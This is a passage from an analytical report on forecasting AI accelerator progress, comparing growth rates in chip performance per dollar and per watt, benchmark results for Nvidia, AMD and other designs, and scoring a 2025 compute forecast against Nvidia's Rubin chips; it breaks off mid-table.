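If Epoch AI had switched methods in October 2024, when Rahman published the 30% rate, its headline growth rate would have fallen to about 10%. The index rose later because buyers moved to Blackwell chips. In Epoch AI's annual averages, a dollar bought 23% more performance in 2024 than in 2023, and 91% more in 2025 than in 2024. The series includes only one complete change of generation, so replacing 30% with 49% in a long-range forecast would be a mistake unless separate evidence shows that chips are now improving faster.

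### Broad samples and narrow ones

The best argument for a broad sample comes from Epoch AI's 2022 study. Performance per dollar grew by 40% a year among its 26 machine-learning GPUs, compared with 33% among all 470 GPUs. Epoch AI suspected that part of this difference came from AI laboratories spending more on better GPUs over time. The older machine-learning GPUs offered middling value for their day, while the newer ones were among the best. The trend in such a sample partly reflects changes in which chips buyers chose, and that source of growth ends once they are buying the best ones available.

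The difference between the groups may also be due to chance. The 95% interval for the 26 GPUs runs from 25% to 57% a year, which easily includes the rate for the full sample. Epoch AI concluded that a doubling time of two years was too short and that about 2.5 years described the period better.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) nevertheless use the faster figure in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, where they write that the price-performance of AI accelerators doubled approximately every two years between 2006 and 2021. The figure is background for their theory of how AI capabilities spread from large developers to smaller ones, which doesn't depend on the exact rate. A numerical forecast would depend on it, because doubling every two years gives a 32-fold gain in a decade, while doubling every 2.5 years gives a 16-fold gain.

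Narrow samples are chosen with hindsight. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are an obvious choice today because Nvidia won the market, but an analyst in 2010 could not have known which company to follow. Forecasts based only on the winner's history may overestimate how fast the next winner will improve. Broad samples avoid this problem and make it harder to pick chips that support a conclusion.

A broad sample can give a precise estimate of the wrong growth rate. The 2022 study's 95% interval for all 470 GPUs is only 29% to 36% a year, but it describes FP32 arithmetic, which matrix units were already replacing in machine learning. Adding more graphics cards would have narrowed the interval without making the estimate more representative of the chips AI developers buy. For forecasts of AI computing capacity, a narrow sample of data-centre chips seems the better starting point, with the broad sample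 used to check whether the narrow sample's growth is unusual.

Studies also define the "best" chips differently. For its per-dollar trend, Epoch AI counted as best the 57 GPUs that had the highest FP32 performance per dollar each month. Del Sozzo and colleagues chose the fastest chip of each year regardless of value. In both studies, the best chips improved more slowly per dollar than the whole sample, but for different reasons that have different implications for forecasts. In Epoch AI's 2022 data, ordinary cards were catching up with the best-value ones. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the fastest products were becoming more expensive.

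### Checks that a forecaster can run

A regression on performance per watt for the P100, V100, A100, H100 and B200 gives growth of 45% a year. To test whether this result depends on a single chip, the table shows the growth rate with each chip removed in turn.

| Chip removed | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| P100 | 28% |
| V100 | 55% |
| A100 | 45% |
| H100 | 44% |
| B200 | 53% |

Removing the A100 or the H100 barely changes the growth rate, because both are in the middle of the period and close to the trend line. Removing the P100 lowers the rate by 17 percentage points. In larger datasets it is better to remove a whole generation at a time, since removing one of ten V100 entries would leave nine almost identical ones. The same test is useful for DEA, where one unusual product can define the frontier.

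A forecaster can fit the trend from every plausible first year and plot the resulting growth rates. If the rates vary little once the series starts in or after a certain year, as they do for performance per watt from the V100 onward, something specific probably happened before that year. Varying the end of the series is also worthwhile, especially if the newest chip has only an announcement date or preliminary specifications.

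Adding a term for matrix units to the five-chip regression splits the improvement into growth of 28% a year and a one-time 4.5-fold jump. Because the P100 is the only chip without matrix units, the term accounts for its entire distance from the trend, and the growth rate is the same as if the P100 were left out. The data therefore cannot show whether the jump came only from matrix units or from other changes between the P100 and the V100. A longer series with several chips on each side of the jump would give a better estimate.

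For its 2022 study, Epoch AI excluded GPUs from before 2006 because their speeds were hard to verify and they predated general-purpose computing on GPUs. It also excluded the 16-bit speeds of 20 GPUs, which were about 60 times lower than their 32-bit speeds and which it thought might be errors. Both decisions were reasonable, but readers can judge their effect only if the analyst also reports the fit with those data included. Epoch AI did check the effect of leaving out GPUs with missing prices. It fitted the performance trend to all 1,848 GPUs with known speeds and found almost the same growth as in the smaller sample with known prices.

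The refitted Epoch AI data support growth rates of 33%, 45% or 50% a year, depending on which chips are included. Publishing all three, with the rule that defines each sample, lets readers choose the one that suits their decision. It also gives a more honest range than the confidence interval of any single fit. Over five years, these rates imply gains of 4.2-fold, 6.4-fold and 7.6-fold, so a plan that works only at the highest rate depends on leaving out the slower chips.

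## How delivered performance departs from the specification

Nearly all of these growth rates rest on peak performance, but real workloads obtain only part of a chip's peak. Utilization is the share that they obtain:

delivered performance = peak performance × utilization.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes a utilization of 40% when it estimates how large a system each major training run needed. If utilization never changed, it would cancel out of a growth rate. If it moves from u₁ to u₂ over t years while peak performance grows at a rate g, delivered performance grows by

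(1 + g) × (u₂ / u₁)^(1/t) − 1

a year. A rise from 35% to 45% over five years would turn 40% annual growth in peak performance into 47% growth in delivered performance. Utilization depends on the workload, the memory, the links between chips and the software, so a specification sheet can't show which way it is moving.

### The roofline model

The earlier comparison of the A100 and H100 at different numbers of operations per byte used a rule known as the roofline model. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use the same rule to explain why accelerators often run language models far below their peak speed. It sets an upper limit:

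performance ≤ min(P, B × I),

where P is peak arithmetic performance, B is memory bandwidth and I is the number of operations that the workload performs per byte read from memory. The changeover from one limit to the other comes at P / B, which in FP16 is 295 operations per byte for the H100 (989 / 3.35) and 281 for the B200 (2,250 / 8).

Running a language model involves both cases. In the prefill phase, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. In the decode phase, it generates the answer one token at a time. Consider a model with 8 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each, which takes up 16 gigabytes. Each token requires about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion operations. To generate one token for a single user in decode, the chip has to read all 16 gigabytes, so it performs about one operation per byte. In prefill with a 2,000-token prompt, the chip uses each parameter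 it reads for all 2,000 tokens, so it performs about 2,000 operations per byte.

| Task | Operations per byte | H100 limit | B200 limit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, one user | 1 | 3.35 TFLOP/s (209 tokens/s) | 8.0 TFLOP/s (500 tokens/s) | 2.4× |
| Prefill, 2,000 tokens | 2,000 | 989 TFLOP/s (61,800 tokens/s) | 2,250 TFLOP/s (140,600 tokens/s) | 2.3× |

Generating text for a single user can reach only 0.3% of the H100's peak arithmetic throughput. Operators raise utilization by generating text for a batch of users together, so that the chip reads the parameters once for the whole batch.

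The two gains are similar because Nvidia raised bandwidth and FP16 performance by almost the same factor. They diverge if the arithmetic moves from FP8 on the H100 to FP4 on the B200 while the stored data stay at 8 bits. Compute-bound work then speeds up 4.5-fold, but memory-bound work still speeds up only 2.4-fold. From the A100 to the H100, the gains were uneven even in FP16, at 3.2-fold for compute-bound work and 1.6-fold for memory-bound work. From the V100 to the B200, the compute limit rose 18-fold (51% a year) and the bandwidth limit rose 8.9-fold (37% a year). A forecaster who expects AI developers to spend most of their computing on decode should therefore give more weight to the bandwidth series.

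Memory size also limits how many users a chip can serve at once. During decode, the chip stores a record of each user's conversation so far, called the key-value cache, and rereads it for every new token. Patel and Singh calculate that for Llama 3 8B, a model of the size used above, each cache reaches 17.2 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. An 80-gigabyte H100 can hold the parameters and three caches of that size, while the GB200 version of Blackwell, with 192 gigabytes, can hold the parameters and ten.

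The H100 takes 20.2 milliseconds to read all of this once (67.6 gigabytes at 3,350 GB/s), and the GB200 takes 23.5 milliseconds (188 gigabytes at 8,000 GB/s). The H100 can therefore generate up to 149 tokens per second across its three users, and the GB200 up to 426 across its ten. This 2.9-fold gain is larger than the improvement in either arithmetic or bandwidth because more users share each reading of the parameters.

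### Links and software

Large models run on many chips, which have to exchange partial results. The chips can do some of this while they calculate, but any exchange they have to wait for adds to the total time. If they spend 20% of each step waiting, and a new generation calculates 2.3 times as fast but uses the same links, a step takes 0.2 + 0.8 / 2.3 ≈ 0.55 of its former time. The chips then complete steps about 1.8 times as fast, instead of 2.3 times.

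Faster links can also produce a large gain with almost no change in the chip. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system connects 72 Blackwell GPUs closely enough to work as one unit, whereas an ordinary B200 server connects eight. The specified FP16 peaks of the GPUs in the two systems differ by only 11%. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared the systems on DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. When each user received 60 tokens per second, a GPU in the larger system generated almost three times as many tokens as one in the B200 server. At 130 tokens per second per user, the advantage nearly disappeared because the batches were small enough for eight GPUs to handle.

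Software can change a chip's utilization after the chip is installed. NVIDIA reports that GB300 performance in training DeepSeek-V3 rose from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU over three months in 2026. If the GB300 has the same dense 8-bit peak as the GB200, about 5,000 TFLOP/s, utilization rose from 26% to 33%.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Nvidia's engineers gained about 8% by merging small operations and running whole training steps without waiting for the central processor. They gained another 5% from faster code for routing the tokens, 8% from overlapping communication with calculation, and 4% from balancing the work between groups of GPUs. The four gains multiply to 1.27, which matches the total.

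### Measured gains between generations

MLPerf is a family of standard tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Vendors choose which tests to enter and tune their own systems. NVIDIA published per-GPU results for DeepSeek R1 from the September 2025 inference round. The H200 has the same arithmetic throughput as the H100 but larger and faster memory. It generated 1,253 tokens per second in the offline test, where all requests are available at the start, and 556 in the server test, where requests arrive over time and must be answered quickly. The GB200 generated 4,024 in the offline test and 2,327 in the server test, and the GB300 generated 5,842 and 2,907.

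The table compares these gains with the specified ones. MLCommons did not verify the H200 results.

| Step | Test | Specified gain in FP16 | Specified gain, lowest formats | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 to GB200 | Offline | 2.5× | 5.1× | 3.2× |
| H200 to GB200 | Server | 2.5× | 5.1× | 4.2× |
| GB200 to GB300 | Offline | 1.0× | 1.5× | 1.45× |
| GB200 to GB300 | Server | 1.0× | 1.5× | 1.25× |

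Every measured gain is larger than the specified gain in FP16 and smaller than the specified gain in the lowest-precision formats. A forecaster could treat these two specified gains as a range for tests of this kind, though results could fall outside it.

Later software improvements raised the GB300's performance by more than its hardware had raised it over the GB200's. In the April 2026 round, according to StorageReview, 288 GB300s generated 2,494,310 tokens per second in the offline test and 1,555,110 in the server test. That is 8,661 and 5,400 per GPU, or 1.5 and 1.9 times the results of six months earlier. The largest server gain NVIDIA reports is 2.7-fold, by the cloud company Nebius. Comparing the Nebius result with the H200's older score gives a 14-fold gain, whereas using only results from September 2025 gives 5.2-fold.

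Rubin's first MLPerf results show a smaller gain over the GB300 than its specifications suggest. NVIDIA lists 1,183,327 tokens per second for 72 Rubin GPUs on DeepSeek R1 and 2,705,130 for 288 GB300s, which makes Rubin 1.75 times as fast per GPU. Rubin's matrix units have twice Blackwell's 8-bit throughput, and its memory bandwidth is 2.8 times the GB300's (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*). If software improves Rubin's result by the same proportion as it improved the GB300's offline score in the GB300's first six months, Rubin would be 2.6 times as fast per GPU, although further progress on the GB300 would reduce that lead.

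MLPerf is better for tracking one vendor than for ranking several. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* notes that Nvidia, AMD and Intel entered different models, scenarios and system sizes in the April round. Google did not enter its Ironwood TPU, according to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*.

### How the required speed changes the gain

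SemiAnalysis runs an open benchmark, InferenceX, that measures throughput at many speeds per user. Larger batches generate more tokens in total but make each user wait longer, so a system's throughput falls as the speed per user rises. The February 2026 version used close to 1,000 GPUs and covered four years of Nvidia's products and three of AMD's. Patel and colleagues report that a GB200 generated up to 55 times as many tokens as an H100 when each user received 75 tokens per second. The GB300 generated up to 65 times as many as the H100 when both chips used FP8, and up to 100 times as many when the GB300 used FP4.

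These ratios far exceed any improvement in the specifications, but a simple example shows how they can arise. Suppose that throughput falls in a straight line as users demand more speed, until it reaches zero at the system's top speed:

throughput = T × (1 − s / s_max).

Let the old system have T = 1 and a top speed of 100 tokens per second per user, and let the new one double both. At very low speeds, the new system has twice the throughput. At 50 tokens per second the ratio is 3, at 90 it is 11, and at 99 it is 101. Beyond 100 the ratio is undefined because the old system cannot serve any users at those speeds. The same doubling can therefore appear as a gain of twofold or much more, depending on the speed at which the systems are compared.

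The comparisons of Rubin with the GB300 show the same pattern.

| Measure | Rubin's gain over the GB300 |
|---|---|
| Specified dense FP16 per GPU (preliminary) | 1.6× |
| MLPerf, DeepSeek R1, per GPU | 1.75× |
| DeepSeek R1 per megawatt, up to 100 tokens/s per user | about 2× |
| The same, around 200 tokens/s | about 4× |
| The same, at 300 tokens/s | 5.4× |
| Coding agents per megawatt, at 160 tokens/s | up to 30× |

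Ibarra and colleagues attribute the 5.4-fold gain to the GB300 being at the very end of its curve. They took the Rubin figures for DeepSeek R1 from tests that the cloud company CoreWeave ran on an engineering sample, and they had not verified those figures independently. NVIDIA measured the 30-fold gain itself on AgentX, a SemiAnalysis test, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result.

AgentX replays long coding sessions, in which the system can often reuse earlier work stored in memory. SemiAnalysis built it from 393 recorded sessions of its own staff. SemiAnalysis considers tests with a fixed input and output length a closer measure of the chip and its basic software, because they involve no reuse. The figures of about two- to fourfold therefore seem more useful than the 30-fold figure for estimating hardware progress, though a company that mainly sells fast coding agents could reasonably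 prefer the larger one.

A new chip's measured gain depends on how recent the older chip's software is. CoreWeave announced that Rubin achieved a tenfold gain per megawatt over the GB200 at about 150 tokens per second per user, but its GB200 figures dated from 2025. At 200 tokens per second, Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin's cost per token was a fifth that of a GB200 running the 2025 software and a third that of one running the July 2026 software, so the newer software had made the GB200 about 1.7 times as cost-effective.

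Comparing an old and a new chip on the same day understates the hardware gain, because the old chip's software has been tuned while the new chip's is still an early version. Comparing them at the same age overstates the gain, because the new chip's software includes techniques that engineers invented in the meantime and that could also run on the old chip. The underlying gain probably lies between the two results.

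Software gains also fade as a chip matures. Patel and colleagues found that B200 throughput had doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026, while H200 throughput had not changed in one of Nvidia's main software packages. By contrast, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* reports a 110-fold improvement in 26 days for DeepSeek V4 Pro on AMD's MI355X. The first working version had generated only about 20 tokens per second per GPU, so the improvement reflects the poor starting point more than AMD's chip.

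### Formats in practice

Several InferenceX results separate the effect of the chip from that of its number format. On the model GLM-5, the B200 in FP4 delivered up to 3.65 times the performance per dollar of an H200 in FP8. SemiAnalysis attributes a factor of about 1.2 to the chip generation and a factor between 2.4 and 3.0 to the 4-bit version of the model and the software written for it.

The split is similar for Kimi K2.5. An H200 using 4-bit integers cost 2.71 to 2.95 times as much per token as a B200 running in its native 4-bit format, and a B200 using those same integers cost 2.45 to 2.74 times as much. Changing the chip without changing the format therefore gave only about a 1.1-fold gain.

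These same-format gains are well below the twofold gain in specified FP16 performance per dollar from the H100 to Blackwell, partly because InferenceX counts the full cost of ownership and compares Blackwell with the H200, which is better than the H100. Format gains account for most of the improvement that users obtained, which strengthens the case for forecasting them separately.

Measured gains can also exceed those implied by the specifications. In the AgentX test, SemiAnalysis found that the B300 in FP4 delivered 12 times the performance per dollar of an H100 on Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters. The specifications imply a gain of 4.3 times, using each chip's rating at its lowest-precision format and Epoch AI's prices of $43,000 for the B300 and $26,000 for the H100. Memory size and the required speed could both contribute to the gap.

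### Eight designs on the same models

Comparisons between unrelated designs depart even more from the specification. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied eight platforms: Nvidia's A100 and H100, AMD's MI300X, Google's TPU v5e, Intel's first-generation Gaudi, and chips from Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. Cerebras builds a processor from an entire wafer. Cerebras and Groq keep the model in SRAM, fast memory on the chip, instead of HBM.

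The researchers measured the time each platform took to generate a token with Llama 3.1 8B in small batches. They ran the model directly on the hardware where they could and used online services for Groq and SambaNova. The table lists three of the results with the specified bandwidth of the memory that holds the model.

| Platform | Bandwidth per chip, relative to H100 | Measured speed, relative to H100 |
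|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-3 | 6,300× | 4.4× |
| Groq | 24× | 3.3× |
| SambaNova SN-40 | 0.6× | 2.1× |

Cerebras had far more memory bandwidth but was only modestly faster, presumably because other delays take up most of the time once memory is that fast. The Groq and SambaNova services spread a model over many chips, so bandwidth per chip predicts their speed poorly. A Groq chip holds only 0.23 gigabytes, so an 8-billion-parameter model stored in 16 bits would fill about 70 chips.

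For larger models, Golden and colleagues calculated speed and energy per token from the specifications, then added communication overhead. Llama 3.1 70B needs between 2 and 576 accelerators, depending on the platform. With a prompt of 128,000 tokens and a batch size of one, Groq was on the speed-energy frontier for decode until they included communication. Cerebras had the best combination of speed and energy at small batch sizes, and SambaNova, the MI300X, the H100 and the TPU joined the frontier as batches grew. With the 405-billion-parameter version, the H100 and MI300X were on the frontier even at a batch size of one. So no single ranking of the eight platforms would suit every buyer.

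**Measured power.** According to the specifications, a Cerebras system needs 0.54 times the power of H100s with the same peak performance, which makes it 1.85 times as efficient. But during decode, the Nvidia GPUs drew only 50% to 60% of their TDP, while the Cerebras system drew all of its TDP. If both achieved the same share of their peak performance, that difference in power draw alone would cancel Cerebras' advantage.

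Idle power adds to the problem. It was 20% of TDP for the Nvidia and AMD GPUs, 30% for Gaudi, 40% for SambaNova and 80% for Cerebras. For a chip that is busy a fraction d of the time, the energy per unit of work is proportional to

[d × busy power + (1 − d) × idle power] / d.

An H100 that draws 55% of TDP while decoding uses 1.8 times as much energy per token when it is busy 30% of the time (d = 30%) as when it is always busy. For Cerebras the factor is 2.9, so it might be efficient for a developer with steady demand but would not be for one with occasional users.

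Golden and colleagues report that moving a byte 161 millimetres across the Cerebras wafer takes 34,454 times less energy than sending it between H100s. However, their printed formula divides power by time, although energy is power multiplied by time. The wafer plausibly uses less energy, but the size of the difference is doubtful unless the formula is a misprint.

Delivered performance again depended partly on software. Disabling optimizations on the H100 raised the time per token by up to 2.14 times. On Groq, 13 software versions over six months made no significant difference. Getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half of coordination with the company, so a buyer without that help might have gotten none of the specified performance.

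Efficiency also depends on whether the analyst divides by power or by energy. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) measured the power and time that accelerators needed to answer individual queries. For chips suited to local use, such as those in personal computers and workstations, hardware advances between 2023 and 2025 raised accuracy per watt 1.7-fold and accuracy per joule 5.9-fold. Accuracy per watt ignores how long an answer takes, so it does not reflect gains in speed. The per-joule gain is the one to compare with performance per watt elsewhere, because operations per second per watt are the same as operations per joule.

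### The efficiency of whole systems

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* fitted trends to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. Their 16-bit performance per watt, counting all the power the data centre needs, rose 1.34-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43. This agrees with the study's finding that performance grew 2.5-fold a year while power doubled every 13 months, or grew 1.9-fold a year, since 2.5 / 1.9 ≈ 1.32.

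Improvements in cooling and power supply contributed little to the 34% annual growth in efficiency. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the usual measure of their overhead, is the total power entering a data centre divided by the power that reaches the computers. Improvements in PUE raised efficiency by less than 5% a year, so the hardware must have improved by at least 1.34 / 1.05 − 1 ≈ 28% a year. That is close to the 27% a year between the V100 and the B200, as expected, since the V100 was the dominant chip at the start of the period. Removing all the overhead from a site with a PUE of 1.15 would give a one-time efficiency gain of 15%, while growth of 34% a year gives a 5.8-fold gain in six years.

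The study divides peak performance by peak power, so it has the same limits as chip specifications. Where an owner had not published the power requirement, the researchers estimated it from the number and type of chips. They assumed a fixed ratio between the power of the chips and that of the other computing equipment, so their estimates would miss savings from a more efficient network. But benchmark data give almost the same rate of improvement. The most efficient machines on the TOP500 list improved 1.31-fold a year between 2013 and 2023, according to figures the study cites.

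### One trend or several

These differences between designs are a reason to abandon the single trend line. FLOP/s and HBM bandwidth tracked progress reasonably well while almost all accelerators were GPUs or similar chips, but they describe other designs badly. Groq's chips contain no HBM, so a chart of HBM bandwidth leaves them out. Golden and colleagues put the chips' peak performance per square millimetre at 0.11 times the H100's, which looks like a step backwards, yet Groq's service generated tokens 3.3 times as fast. A chip with one model's parameters wired permanently into its circuits would be even harder to place, because it hardly needs to fetch parameters from memory but can't run a different model.

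The alternative is to model each class of chip separately, starting from whatever limits its performance. For wafer-scale processors, the limit might be the factory's ability to connect circuits across a whole wafer. For chips that rely on SRAM, it is the cost and density of that memory and the number of chips that a large model needs. For GPUs, it is often low utilization. A forecaster would follow the work on each bottleneck in design, manufacturing and deployment, and estimate how performance would change if engineers removed it. Forecasters could use such a model to predict a sudden jump that they would miss with a fitted line. Regulators might also use it to identify a chip that delivers far more performance than they would expect from its TPP.

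The measurements above support the criticism of peak figures better than they support the proposed replacement. Most of the newer classes have had too few generations to estimate a growth rate. The forecaster would have to judge when each bottleneck will stop limiting performance, and such judgements are harder to check than an extrapolated trend.

New designs also affect total computing capacity only as buyers adopt them. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs account for about 80% of accelerator revenue. If a new design took 5% of spending and delivered three times as much useful work per dollar, average work per dollar would rise by only 10% (0.95 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.10). For forecasts of a few years, separate models are probably most useful as a check on the main trend. Over ten or twenty years, a new design could take over the market, and the main trend would then no longer apply.

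Peak figures are better than benchmark results for comparing chips across decades because they form a consistent series. Analysts can trace peak figures for Nvidia's data-centre chips back to 2007, but DeepSeek R1, a model used in benchmarks, appeared only in 2025, and benchmark organisers replace their models as AI changes. A series of measured results would have to join many short segments, each with different software.

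Specifications can also predict measured efficiency well among related chips. Zhuo, Oyanguren and colleagues (2026), in *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for high energy physics experiments*, tested ten Nvidia GPUs from four generations on software that selects particle collisions at CERN's LHCb experiment. They fitted the formula

throughput = k × (cores × clock speed)^0.59 × (memory bandwidth)^0.28,

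where k is a constant. It matched the measured throughput to within about 3%. Combined with a model of power draw, it reproduced the number of collisions processed per joule to within a few percent for all ten GPUs and ranked them correctly.

The power model was necessary because only five of the ten chips reached their TDP. The others drew 9% to 28% less, even though the monitoring software showed them as fully occupied. Delivered throughput also rose more slowly than the specifications. Doubling both the specified arithmetic rate and bandwidth would multiply throughput by 2^0.87 ≈ 1.8, so if both grew by 50% a year, throughput would grow by 42%.

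Zhuo and colleagues fitted the formula to the same ten GPUs they compared it with, so the close match isn't yet a test of forecasting. The software also doesn't use matrix units, the main source of performance in AI. Still, an analyst could use the method as a practical compromise by measuring an AI workload on a few related chips, estimating how strongly its performance responds to arithmetic and bandwidth, and applying those exponents to the long series of specifications. The analyst would need to re-estimate the exponents whenever the software or the design changed substantially.

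## Turning a growth rate into a forecast

To turn a growth rate into a forecast, an analyst needs a starting value, a horizon and an assumption about whether and how the rate will change over that period. Data on past chips can support the starting value but can't show which assumption is right. Forecasters of AI hardware use four main approaches: assuming a constant rate, fitting an experience curve, following a vendor's roadmap, and multiplying separately estimated components.

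### A constant rate

The simplest forecast assumes a constant growth rate. At 30% a year, efficiency grows 2.9-fold from 2026 to 2030. At 49%, it grows 4.9-fold. To put the gap in dollars, suppose a group of companies wants 100 million H100-equivalents. At the end of 2025, an H100-equivalent cost about $11,200 on average, based on Epoch AI's index ($26,000 / 2.32). The table uses this as the 2026 price.

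| Growth in performance per dollar | Gain by 2030 | Cost of 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0× | $1,120 billion |
| 30% a year | 2.9× | $392 billion |
| 49% a year | 4.9× | $227 billion |

The two growth rates give cost estimates that differ by $165 billion for the same computing, excluding servers and buildings. Neither rate is per watt, so forecasting power requires separate rates. Computing that draws 30 gigawatts in 2026 would draw 11.5 gigawatts in 2030 if energy efficiency grows 27% a year, as it did from the V100 to the B200, or 7.8 gigawatts if it grows at Rahman's rate of 40% a year.

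A forecast can extend a constant growth rate without a theory of why chips improve, but then it provides no way to tell when the trend will end. The failed exascale forecasts of 2007 and 2008 assumed a constant rate. The forecast also depends on the period used to measure the rate. Epoch AI has estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022, while its November 2026 dashboard shows quarterly sales of capacity growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over four years, these rates compound to 119-fold and 39-fold.

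One way to check an extrapolated trend is to compare what it would require with what factories, investors and power companies could plausibly supply. For example, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading system of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power.

### Experience curves

An experience curve ties cost to cumulative output instead of the calendar. Theodore Wright proposed the idea in 1936, after observing that aircraft became cheaper to build as factories made more of them. The usual form is

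cost = a × Q^(−b),

where Q is everything produced so far and a and b are constants. Each doubling of Q cuts the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−b).

Epoch AI's quarterly data allow a rough estimate for AI chips. Buyers acquired about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2023, 5.0 million in 2024 and 15.7 million in 2025. If 2 million existed before 2023, the cumulative total grew 7.2-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Average performance per dollar rose 2.35-fold between the two years, so

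b = ln 2.35 / ln 7.2 ≈ 0.433,

and each doubling of output cut the cost of computing by about 26%.

If cumulative output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the experience curve predicts that performance per dollar will grow by a factor of 2.5^0.433 ≈ 1.49 a year. This matches the 49% trend because both come from the same data. If cumulative output grows only 1.25-fold a year, the experience curve predicts 10% annual growth in performance per dollar, while the constant rate still predicts 49%.

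The choice between Wright's law, which ties progress to cumulative production, and a constant exponential in time depends on why chips improve. A slowdown in sales would slow progress if designers and factories learn by producing, but not if progress comes from research that would have happened anyway. Past data rarely separate these explanations because output usually rises with time. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the constant exponential close behind.

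The chip estimate has its own flaw because it measures output in H100-equivalents. That measure already includes improvements in the chips, so better chips raise both sides of the equation. Counting chips or wafers would avoid this, though a count of chips would treat an H20 and a GB300 as the same amount of experience.

### Vendor roadmaps

A forecaster looking only two years ahead can use the vendor's plans. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* reported that Nvidia's 2025 roadmap for Rubin promised a 3.3-fold gain over the GB300 system in 8-bit training. At about 5,000 TFLOP/s for the GB300, that implied 16,500 TFLOP/s per Rubin GPU, which is within 6% of the 17,500 Nvidia now lists.

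The memory bandwidth specification was less stable. The roadmap gave 13 TB/s per GPU. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported 22 TB/s. Nvidia's product page now lists 19.2 TB/s, which is 2.4 times the GB300's bandwidth. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical commentary from January, calculated a 2.74-fold gain from the specifications of the time, and the figure of 2.8 from Ibarra and colleagues presumably comes from the same specifications.

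A roadmap can also be accurate but misleading. Nvidia advertised Rubin's 50,000 TFLOP/s of 4-bit inference as five times Blackwell's, but that ratio compares what Nvidia's specifications list as a sparse figure for Rubin with Blackwell's dense figure of 10,000. The increase is 3.5-fold if both figures are dense and 2.5-fold if both are sparse. Nvidia also changed the rack's name from NVL144, based on the number of dies, to NVL72, based on the number of packages, so a reader who took both names literally would think the rack had lost half its GPUs.

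Performance per package can rise without any gain in efficiency. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* reports that Rubin Ultra, the next step on the roadmap, is planned for 2027 with four compute dies, about 100,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 and a power draw of 3.6 kilowatts. Rubin has two dies, delivers 50,000 TFLOP/s and draws 1.8 kilowatts. If those plans hold, performance per package will double in a year while performance per watt stays the same.

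### The AI 2027 forecast, built from parts

The fourth approach splits a future chip into components and estimates each one:

performance gain = gain in die area × gain from the process node × gain from design.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI development published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, relied partly on such a calculation. Dean (2025) projected in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, that the world's AI computing capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year. Producing more chips would contribute a factor of 1.65, and making them more efficient, measured as performance per unit of die area, would contribute a factor of 1.35.

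The 1.35 was Epoch AI's historical trend. Dean then checked it against the chips that were coming. The H100 does about 1,000 TFLOP/s in FP16 and the Blackwell generation about 2,500. Rubin, he estimated, would do 6,000, thanks to 1.2 times the die area, a gain of 1.7 from moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and 1.1 from everything else. That made Rubin six times as fast as the H100. Dean attributed 2.4 of the six to die area, which left a gain in efficiency of

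6 / 2.4 = 2.5,

and 2.5-fold over three years is about 1.35-fold a year.

The match is weaker than it looks. The three Rubin factors multiply to 2.24, but going from 2,500 to 6,000 requires a factor of 2.4. The three years are counted from the H100's period of widest use to Rubin's. First shipments were four years apart, in 2022 and 2026, and 2.5-fold growth over four years is only 26% a year. The trend may also measure a different quantity, since Epoch AI's well-known 35% was growth in performance per chip, which includes gains from larger dies, whereas Dean applied 1.35 after taking die area out.

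Dean noted that Nvidia had presented its 2025 roadmap too late for him to use. His forecast is a fair test of the method because he estimated the specifications without seeing them.

### Scoring it against Rubin

Rubin arrived on time. Dean expected mass production in late 2026, and Nvidia announced on 17 November that its Rubin rack had shipped. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), which is 19% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the three months to 25 October.

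Rubin's speed is harder to compare with the forecast, because the result depends on the number format. Nvidia lists 4,000 TFLOP/s in dense FP16, a third less than the forecast. But Dean defined an H100-equivalent by total processing performance (TPP), and Rubin's 17,500 TFLOP/s in FP8 give it a TPP of 140,000, or 8.9 H100s instead of the six he forecast. Dean had assumed, reasonably in 2025, that all formats would improve together. In Rubin, halving the bits from 16 to 8 multiplies the speed by 4.4 instead of doubling it.

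The next table compares the parts of the forecast with what Nvidia built, starting from Dean's 2,500 TFLOP/s for Blackwell. It assumes that each of Rubin's two dies, like Blackwell's, is close to the largest size that chip-making equipment can pattern. The node row uses transistor counts. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives 336 billion for Rubin.

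| Gain from Blackwell to Rubin | Forecast | Actual, FP16 | Actual, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die area | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
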